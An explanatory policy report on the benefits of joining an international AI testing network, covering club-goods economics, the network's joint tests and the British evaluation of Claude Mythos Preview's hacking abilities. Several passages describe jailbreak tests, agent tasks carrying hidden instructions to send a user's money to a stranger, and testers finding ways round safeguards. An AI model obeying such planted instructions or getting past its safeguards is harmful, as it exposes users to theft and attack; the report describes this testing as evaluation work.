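# Shared AI Test Results and Early Model Access as Benefits of Joining an AI Coalition

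## What are AI testing networks, and when does shared information reward membership?

An AI testing network is a group of governments whose specialists examine advanced AI models and share part of what they learn with one another. The main one today is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which has ten members. Members of such a group may hope for joint test findings, early use of models that the public cannot yet buy, and threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. The usefulness of these benefits to a government is not enough reason to join, because governments outside the group can still read published reports and newspapers, and allies sometimes pass information on to them.

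### What an AI safety institute does

In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce to concentrate its government's work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By November it had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) noted that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their staff did research, helped to develop standards and worked with industry and other governments, and testing was central to all this work.

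"AI safety institute" has since become a general label for a government body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name, and those names change often. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

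The institutes' basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) covers an evaluation that AISI described on 1 December 2026. AISI staff had spent five months building a simulated computer network for a fictional company with sensitive research to protect. They then had two OpenAI models attack it. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with an attack. Both succeeded, and the faster one, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. A government that gets such a result early learns about attacks its own networks may soon face. However, AISI published this result in a blog post, so members and outsiders could read it on the same day.

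The value of shared test results depends heavily on when the testing happens. Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to use a model before its developer releases it. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), from the think tank CFG, lists tests both before and after release among the tasks of the British and American institutes. An institute loses most of its head start once a model is on sale, because any customer, including a criminal, can then probe it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, outsiders can probe it without an account.

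### How the Network arose

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network. The text they adopted, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), also lists steps that their cooperation "may include". One is to share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate", but the text creates no duty to share anything.

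The Network's membership took some months to settle. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and looked like future members, but in September 2024 the American government confirmed Kenya as the last of the initial group, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union. When the Network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became chair. An American fact sheet on the meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), listed four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. By then the members had also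 piloted their first joint test, on a model from Meta.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). They also changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, dropping the word "safety". The American tone shifted further than the British one. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network nevertheless had the same ten members when it met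 again in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The Network has no power to demand a model from a developer, order a test or delay a release. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written just before the first meeting, said that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions, and that it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. The members have since added a coordinator and a guidance document on testing, but neither gives the Network power over developers. One member, the EU AI Office, which represents the European Union, does have such power because it enforces the EU's AI Act. That power comes from European law, and the office cannot share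 it with the other nine members.

### Information as a club good

Economists call a good excludable if its provider can keep it from those who do not pay or belong, and non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others. A loaf of bread is excludable and rival, while street lighting is non-rival and hard to withhold from anyone in the street. A club good is excludable and largely non-rival, so members can keep outsiders from using it and share it with little or no loss to each other.

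The American economist James Buchanan worked out the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) to cover goods that fall between the purely private, which one person or family does best to keep to itself, and the purely public, which everybody shares. The standard example is a swimming pool. Suppose a pool costs 12,000 a year to run and twenty members pay 600 each. A twenty-first member lowers the fee to about 571, saving each of the others 29, but makes the pool more crowded. If each of them would pay less than 29 to avoid the extra crowding, the club gains by letting the newcomer in. The club has reached its best size when the crowding from one more member would outweigh the savings in fees. A larger pool costs more but can take more people before it gets crowded, so Buchanan solved for the size of the pool and the membership together, as Essential Scholars (2023) explain in a chapter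 on his work. Fraser and Hollander's *On Membership in Clubs* defines club goods as "shared, but excludable, facilities prone to congestion", such as trunk roads or the telephone system.

Test information partly fits this picture. It is non-rival, since a report on a model's hacking skills is as useful to Canada after Japan has read it. Crowding of the swimming-pool kind hardly arises, but each new member could still leave everyone with less detailed reports. Adan and colleagues pointed out that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they knew the results would be shared abroad. Governments might hold back findings that touch on national security. An institute might also withhold a technique for drawing out a model's full abilities, fearing that a rival country would use it to build stronger systems. This was a forecast made before the Network had met, but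 the incentives behind it are easy to recognise. Adan and colleagues proposed what is in effect a smaller club inside the larger one, with the methods for national-security tests kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

Excludability is the harder of the two conditions to meet. A swimming club can shut out a member who stops paying, but a source can't take back information it has shared. The recipient can easily repeat it, and if it leaks, the source may never learn who was responsible. The source therefore has to rely on the discretion of every government it tells, including the least careful. Even a discreet government can reveal information by acting on it. If it learns of a new kind of attack, it will want to patch its systems and warn its banks, and people who watch those systems and banks can draw conclusions.

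Early access to a model is easier to restrict to members than shared test results are, because the developer can close a tester's account and prevent them from testing the next version. But once they use the model, testers keep what they learn and can share it with non-members.

The members also deliberately share much of their work with outsiders. The testing guidance they completed in July 2026 is open to anyone, and they wrote it for independent evaluators generally. In their 2024 mission statement, they hoped that countries "at all stages of development" would share in the benefits of AI. They might keep a narrower set of material to themselves. Canada's institute, in an essay that the AI Security Institute summarised, argued that evaluators should be open about the purpose and method of tests but practise "selective disclosure", withholding test data on cyberattacks and on chemical,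 biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, as well as what they know about getting round a model's safeguards. If the Network has a club good to offer, it will mostly be this withheld material and early access to models.

### The members' advantage

For a state that is deciding whether to join, the relevant quantity is the members' advantage: the value of what members receive minus the value of what outsiders obtain anyway. The outsider's side includes everything that reaches the state by another road. It may read the published version, hear from an ally, buy the model after release and test it, or commission a private firm to do so. A state joins for the information only if

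members' advantage = value as a member − value as an outsider > cost of membership.

Suppose the information is worth 10 to a member, and a state that stays out would still get 8 of that. The advantage of membership is then only 2. The state should join if the burdens of membership amount to 1, but not if they amount to 3, even though the information is worth more than three times that. In this example, halving what outsiders obtain raises the advantage more than doubling the information's value does. If the value doubles to 20 and outsiders still obtain four fifths of it, the advantage rises from 2 to 4. If the value stays at 10 but outsiders obtain 4 instead of 8, the advantage rises to 6.

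The figures will differ from state to state. According to *Retrospectives*, an article on Buchanan in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he devised his theory of clubs partly because he thought no outside observer could tell what a shared good was worth to each person. A club let each person pay what it was worth to him. It is no easier to tell what membership is worth to a state. A state with a strong testing institute can learn a great deal alone, so it gains less by joining. A state with no testers would learn little outside the coalition, but it may also be unable to act on the technical findings it receives as a member. A candidate also has to guess what it would gain, since the members can hardly show it the confidential material before it joins.

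A country should weigh the benefits of joining against only the money, staff and policy concessions that membership itself adds. Canada's government set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute, but if it wanted an institute anyway, very little of that is a cost of membership. For a country that would build one only to qualify, the full amount counts, and Adan and colleagues thought that such duplication might be wasteful. The Seoul Statement sets no dues. The Network's visible costs are staff time, travel and whatever research the members choose to fund, such as the $7.2 million over four years that South Korea pledged in 2024 for work on AI-generated content. Policy concessions could be a far larger burden, for instance if a stricter coalition required its members to change their AI laws or restrict exports, but the Network's founding text requires none.

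Members therefore give up little at present, so even a small advantage is enough to keep them in the Network. This limits what we can infer from all ten having stayed. Some may also value the Network for reasons other than confidential findings, such as a say in how the world tests AI. NIST has said openly that CAISI uses the meetings to advocate for American interests. A coalition that asked for real concessions would need to offer a much larger advantage to keep its members through information alone.

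Four properties determine whether shared information could reward membership. The first is value, meaning whether the information lets a government do something better or sooner than it otherwise would. The second is excludability, which determines how much of that value outsiders get anyway. The third is durability, because even a well-kept secret loses its value when a newer model makes the finding obsolete, and many findings eventually come out. The fourth is the period of exclusivity, the time between members learning something and outsiders learning it. If that period is shorter than the time a government needs to act, members gain little from hearing first.

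The last property is whether the coalition controls the supply. Unlike a swimming club, which owns its pool, the Network owns no frontier models, so its members' early access depends on the developers and on the host state, the country where a developer is based. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that in 2026 the United States asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AISI before release, then dropped the request. Britain was the Network's coordinator at the time.

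## What do members of testing networks receive that outsiders do not?

The Network's members have published the results of every joint test they have announced, so outsiders can read most of their joint work. The information outsiders lack tends to pass between fewer parties, such as Britain and the United States, or a single developer and a single government. The table below lists the kinds of information from most to least public.

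| Kind of information | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Test software and general methods | Anyone | Yes, apart from some test questions |
| Finished results of joint tests | Anyone | Yes, apart from some model names |
| Raw outputs and unfinished results | The institutes working on the test | Rarely |
| Details of safeguards and ways round them | The developer and the institutes testing its model | In outline at most |
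| Unreleased models | Institutes that the developer admits, chiefly the British and American ones | No |
| Vulnerability reports and threat intelligence | The affected developer and sometimes its rivals | Sometimes, after a repair |

### Software, methods and test questions

Institutes test models with software that puts thousands of questions to them and scores the answers. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* announced the release of its tool, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024, and Singapore's institute did the same with its tool, Moonshot. The American centre released draft guidance on automated testing for public comment in early 2026, according to NIST. It had also posted online its own version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) records that other Network members used this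 version in a joint exercise in 2025. The United States took no part in that exercise, but its code was available to anyone, including non-members.

Institutes have more reason to guard the test questions. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the American centre, about chemical procedures that could be used to help or to harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and that the best scored around 67%. Scale published the scores but kept the questions private, because a model trained on a question can answer it without having the skill the question is meant to measure.

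A government that has the questions, rather than only the scores, could test any model it can access, including new ones, without waiting for someone else to do it. Unpublished questions could therefore be a good benefit to reserve for members, though they would become less useful if too many members handled them carelessly. But DualChem belongs to a partnership between an American company and an American agency, and membership of the Network does not appear to entitle other governments to it.

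### The three joint tests

Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, just before the Network's opening meeting. They wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same results. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, three public sets of questions: school arithmetic, reading comprehension, and a set for comparing performance across fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says the first two sets were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

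On the arithmetic questions, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in how long they let the answers run and how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. On the reading test, the American team, which had spent more time refining its instructions to the model, gave it 82.7 out of 100, almost ten points more than the British team did. A government that receives only a score from a foreign institute can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the testers. The three teams learned this from each other's logs, which outsiders didn't have, and then published the lesson.

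Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and members presented the results in Paris in February 2025. They wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, while Britain led separate work on cybersecurity.

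*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. These findings are indicative, since the testers mostly ran the tests once in each language and had few people to check the answers.

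The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Nine members took part, all but the United States. Singapore led a strand that tested two models in nine languages on tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

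According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested only conversation. This gap probably overstates the danger, because the two exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent that refused a harmless request also failed. The testers also had other AI models judge the agents' behaviour, but these judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. A government with few speakers of a language would therefore be unwise to rely on AI judges alone.

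Britain led the other strand, in which it, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two more models on hacking puzzles. Doubling the limit for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that on 13 to 40% of the tasks a model failed, it had run into faults in the test computer, so the scores may have understated what it could do.

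*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no later joint exercise in the Network's published work up to October 2026. In all three exercises, the members were mainly trying to improve their methods, and outsiders could already download every model they named. The results would have given a government little warning of a new danger even if the members had kept them secret.

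Outsiders have also had some of the benefit without doing the testing. India isn't a member of the Network, but the third exercise covered Hindi and Telugu. Human reviewers disagreed with the AI judges most often in those two languages and Kiswahili, and Indian officials can read these findings in the published reports.

### What the participants kept

The report on the second exercise names the two models but doesn't say which produced which results, and the report on the third identifies its models only as A to F. The institutes that ran the tests know which model is which, and this is useful to a government choosing a model for its tax office. Withholding this information is fairly weak protection against a determined outsider, who could run the public tasks on likely models and see which scores match.

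Participants can also ask each other questions. For example, the full report on the third exercise and AISI's summary of it contradict each other about which of the two hacking models did worse when testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. It is Model E in the report and Model F in the summary. An institute that took part can check the logs or call a colleague to find out which is right, but an outside reader can only guess.

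Practice may be the most valuable thing members gain, but they don't all get the same amount. Adan and colleagues reviewed the reports to see what each institute had done. Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any. In the third exercise, Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. The Kenyans gained experience and credit as co-authors, though nothing in the reports indicates that Kenya could repeat the test alone. The reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so this count could miss some runs. Even so, Canada's lack of recorded runs suggests that national wealth doesn't determine who gets to run the models.

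For a state thinking of joining, what it would learn by taking part matters more than the number of reports. A state that spent its membership translating prompts would learn something about testing in its own language, but it could read the rest without being a member.

### Which information should governments share?

Lara Thurnherr of King's College London tried to work out what Britain and the United States ought to give the Network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, starts with information that would be useful to share, because it would build trust, add to other institutes' capacity or help them agree on risks. She then asks two screening questions:

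1. Could the information include potentially sensitive or proprietary material?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If the answer to both questions is no, the two institutes should share the information by default. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either answer is yes, they should withhold the information from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

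She calls the resulting tiers "No Brainers", the "Gray Area" and "High Trust" information. "No Brainers" include standards for evaluation and risk management, test software, definitions of what counts as an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. The "Gray Area" includes unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results for released models. "High Trust" information includes reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, and proprietary material such as a model's trained parameters.

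Pre-release test results can fall into either of the last two tiers, depending on when the institute shares them. Before release they are "High Trust", since a leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival state, and the developer might then stop cooperating. After release they move to the "Gray Area" because the developer has less to lose, though it may still object to a detailed account of its model's weaknesses.

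This is a sensible way for the two institutes to protect themselves, but it would leave the Network with rather little to offer. The default tier consists largely of things that members now publish, and most of the material worth joining for is in the tier that Thurnherr would withhold from the Network as it stood. She expects the answers to change with circumstances. For example, an institute with the legal power to demand information would have less reason to fear offending a company.

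Governments have followed Thurnherr's scheme closely for the least sensitive items and loosely for the most sensitive. They have given away the software and standards, and they have published the joint results on released models, which she would have weighed case by case. There is no public sign that the Network as a whole receives unreleased models. But AISI has published results that she would have held back even from allies in the Network. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the model's announcement, while the public still had no access to it. A developer may accept publication of a finding if it has a say in what the finding reveals. Thurnherr's two questions leave out that possibility, because she treats disclosure before release as a risk to the relationship with the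 company.

### Unreleased models and the two-country channel

Britain and the United States were cooperating before the Network existed. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that in April 2024 they signed a memorandum under which they planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff. By that November, UK AISI could cite several joint exercises with the American government.

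In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their reports in November and December 2024, when both models were already on sale. During the same weeks, the Network jointly tested Llama, a publicly accessible model, on school arithmetic questions. The two governments could learn about the new models before release, while the other members had to wait for the published reports unless Britain or the United States briefed them privately.

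The institutes kept working with the developers in 2025 under their new names. That September, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that OpenAI had repaired them within one business day. OpenAI also said it had given British testers unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the testers had sent back more than a dozen reports on ways round those safeguards. The public learned that the weaknesses had existed, but the testers and the company kept most of the instructions for exploiting them private.

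Information about safeguards is usually shared this way. The developer needs it most because only the developer can repair the model, and each additional person who reads it before the repair adds risk. In the essay on "selective disclosure", Canada's institute gave similar reasons for keeping such details out of public reports. An ally has less reason to see the full account, unless its own ministries are running the same model and it can switch the model off.

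All these arrangements are voluntary, and outsiders can't see much of them. The British government has declined to say which models AISI is testing, so even a close ally relying on public sources wouldn't know what to ask about. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

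A prospective member can't read the full terms of this access or find out how many models the testers see. It also can't assume that joining the Network would bring it into the two-country channel, because the 2024 memorandum is only between Britain and the United States. Even Britain's place is less secure than it looked, because in 2026 the United States asked developers to hold new models back from AISI.

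### The American centre stops publishing

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told the American centre to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading models. By November, an Associated Press story, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

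The centre had little protection from political pressure by then. It had lost one director within days of hiring him in April and another after a few months, and the head of its parent agency was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the public reports had stopped. The White House gave no specific answers to the Associated Press's questions about the centre. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

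The halt leaves outsiders with less, but it makes membership of the Network more attractive only if members still receive the findings. In the earlier example, halving what outsiders obtained raised the members' advantage from 2 to 6 because members still received the full 10. If the United States stops telling the other members too, they and outsiders may both be left with 4, and the members would have no advantage.

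The other nine members may still get briefings, or they may have lost the American reports along with everyone else. No government has said publicly which is true. Britain is the most likely to be briefed because of its older ties with the centre, but a briefing for Britain would give other countries a reason to build closer ties with Britain, not to join the Network.

The halt also doesn't cover all the centre's work. Scale AI announced DualChem and its scores after the reports stopped, so a company that cooperates with the centre can still publish some of the results. Outsiders then learn what the company chooses to release.

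### Warnings between companies

Threat intelligence goes out of date faster than anything else members receive, and companies hold a great deal of it. A developer can see when someone is using its model to write malicious software, or when an attacker has found a phrase that switches off its safeguards. The same phrase may well work on a competitor's model, so rival companies have an unusual reason to cooperate, since any of them could be attacked next.

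In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Forum is itself a kind of club, and probably fits the theory better than the Network does. A company that tells its rivals about a flaw can expect warnings in return, and all of them have commercial reasons to keep the details private until they have fixed their models.

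Governments are not parties to the agreement. A company can still warn a government directly, for example if it sees a foreign intelligence service using its model, but such warnings go to whichever government the company already deals with. An institute that finds a flaw can also tell the developer, as the American centre did with ChatGPT Agent. Thurnherr thought that detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies were too sensitive for the Network, because a leak would show thieves the companies' weak spots. A state that joined the Network for threat intelligence would therefore depend on what Britain, the United States or the companies chose to share, and none of them has promised to share anything.

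## What is an early test result or early access worth?

Information is worth something to a government when it leads to a better decision. Officials may be glad to have a test report that only confirms what they already planned to do, but it doesn't improve their decision. Economists call the improvement the value of information, and they measure it by comparing how well someone could expect to do with the information and without it.

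### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the next frontier model will let criminals do serious harm, for instance by shutting down hospital computers. The harm would cost 100 if the country were unprepared. Preparing costs 10 and reduces that cost to 30, but the government has to start before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

If it does nothing, its average cost is 20% of 100, or 20. If it prepares, its average cost is a fixed 10 plus 20% of 30, or 16. Without a test, it should therefore prepare.

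With a perfect test, the government prepares only when the model is dangerous. That happens one time in five, at a cost of 10 + 30 = 40. The other four times, the government does nothing and has no costs. Its average cost falls from 16 to 40 / 5 = 8, so the test is worth 16 − 8 = 8.

All of this gain comes from results showing that a model is safe. The government would have prepared for the dangerous model anyway, so the test only saves it the cost of preparing for the safe ones. A government that would not otherwise have prepared gains from being warned about the dangerous model. If preparing cost 15, the average total cost would be slightly lower without preparing (20) than with it (21), and a perfect test would be worth 11, all of it from the warning.

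Outsiders usually learn the result too, but later than members. Suppose a quarter of the original value of 8 depends on acting before outsiders do. The members' advantage is then 2, because outsiders can get the other 6 by acting on the published result. If the institute publishes the result on the day it tells members, their advantage is zero, no matter how good the test is.

### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

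Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April, covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

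Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to string many steps together. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and finished three times. No earlier model had ever finished. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next-best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

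Mythos failed on another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control physical machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with the machinery. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

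These results are an imperfect guide to real attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. But its performance was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

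Such errors reduce what a test is worth. Suppose the test in the example catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The government then prepares for a real danger 16% of the time, at a cost of 40. It prepares needlessly 8% of the time, at a cost of 10, and misses a danger 4% of the time, at a cost of 100. Its average cost is 11.2, so the test is worth 4.8 instead of 8. If a quarter of that value depends on acting early, the members' advantage falls from 2 to 1.2.

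### What Britain did with the result

American officials were the first to act. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). AISI hadn't yet published anything about the model, so the officials must have relied on other information.

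AISI's post doesn't give the date on which its staff received Mythos, so the length of Britain's head start is unclear. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already published general advice on using AI to harden systems and detect threats, in AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. But all the British responses to Mythos on the public record came after Anthropic announced it. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as saying that he woke up to the news on, he thought, the previous Friday, which was three days after the announcement. He may have been describing the public's surprise, and AISI may have briefed other officials privately. Still, the central bank doesn't seem to have had much warning.

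British officials then acted quickly. By 13 April the Bank planned to put Mythos on the agenda of two industry groups that include the Treasury and the NCSC (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026). On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). It cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacks than any model AISI had assessed before, and AISI's estimate that the abilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months instead of every eight.

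Their advice was much less novel. They asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings, which they said were the measures recommended for traditional threats. On 1 May the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a rush of software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’ as AI speeds flaw*. Two weeks later the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement, which the FCA said introduced no new expectations of firms.

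A test adds little when the measures it would inform are cheap and worth taking anyway. If preparing cost 2 instead of 10, the government in the example would prepare without a test, at an average cost of 8. A perfect test would lower that to 6.4, so it would be worth only 1.6. The British government may also have taken costlier steps in secret. Bailey (2026) wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank doesn't discuss its defences in detail. The public record therefore probably understates the response.

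The test did give ministers a reason to believe Anthropic. A company that announces a dangerously capable model is also advertising it, and a government without its own testers can't easily tell a warning from a sales pitch. Ministers could cite their own institute's work, but because AISI had published its findings, ministers in any other country could cite them too.

Officials also interpreted the result differently. About a week after the ministers' letter, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, citing the same evaluation but calling Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models. A government that can question the testers is better placed to resolve such a difference than one that has only the published report, as in the Network's third joint test.

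### Testing a model and using it for defence

Testing access lets a government institute learn what a model can do, while defensive access lets a bank or hospital use the model to find and repair weak points in its own software. Britain's institute had testing access to Mythos in April, but for weeks afterwards British banks could not use it defensively.

Wall Street banks had started testing Mythos internally by 13 April, according to Insurance Journal. On 29 May, Bailey said that British banks still couldn't get access to the model to check their own systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. He also said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis. AISI had published two rounds of results on Mythos by then, but its own access evidently didn't give the banks any right to use the model themselves.

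The difference matters because a bank that reads AISI's report learns that an attacker with Mythos might get in, but still has to find the weakness itself. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Nathanaël Benjamin of the Bank of England told MPs in July that defenders typically get such capabilities before attackers do, which "buys them time" to find weaknesses and prepare to repair them faster. He said firms were by then testing models of this kind on their own systems.

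Officials also tried to get this sort of help directly from the companies. A week after the ministers' letter, the security minister called on leading AI companies to help build defences for critical networks, according to the UK Government. Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of national financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Anthropic agreed, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The Board has members outside the Network, such as Brazil and India, so they could get this information without belonging to a testing coalition.

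### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic offered defensive use of Mythos through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Most of them build or maintain software that many other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's count, because describing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. A few partners have given more specific figures. Cloudflare, which handles much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

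Anthropic gave a fuller account of a separate search, in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table tracks the flaws it rated high or critical. All the figures are Anthropic's, though outside security firms it hired did most of the checking.

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
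| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had sent some of the 530 unchecked, to maintainers who had asked for such reports. It pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

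Later counts cover flaws of all severities and include other Claude models. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%), according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087 (12%), according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). But the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic warns that the November total may include false positives, since it had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

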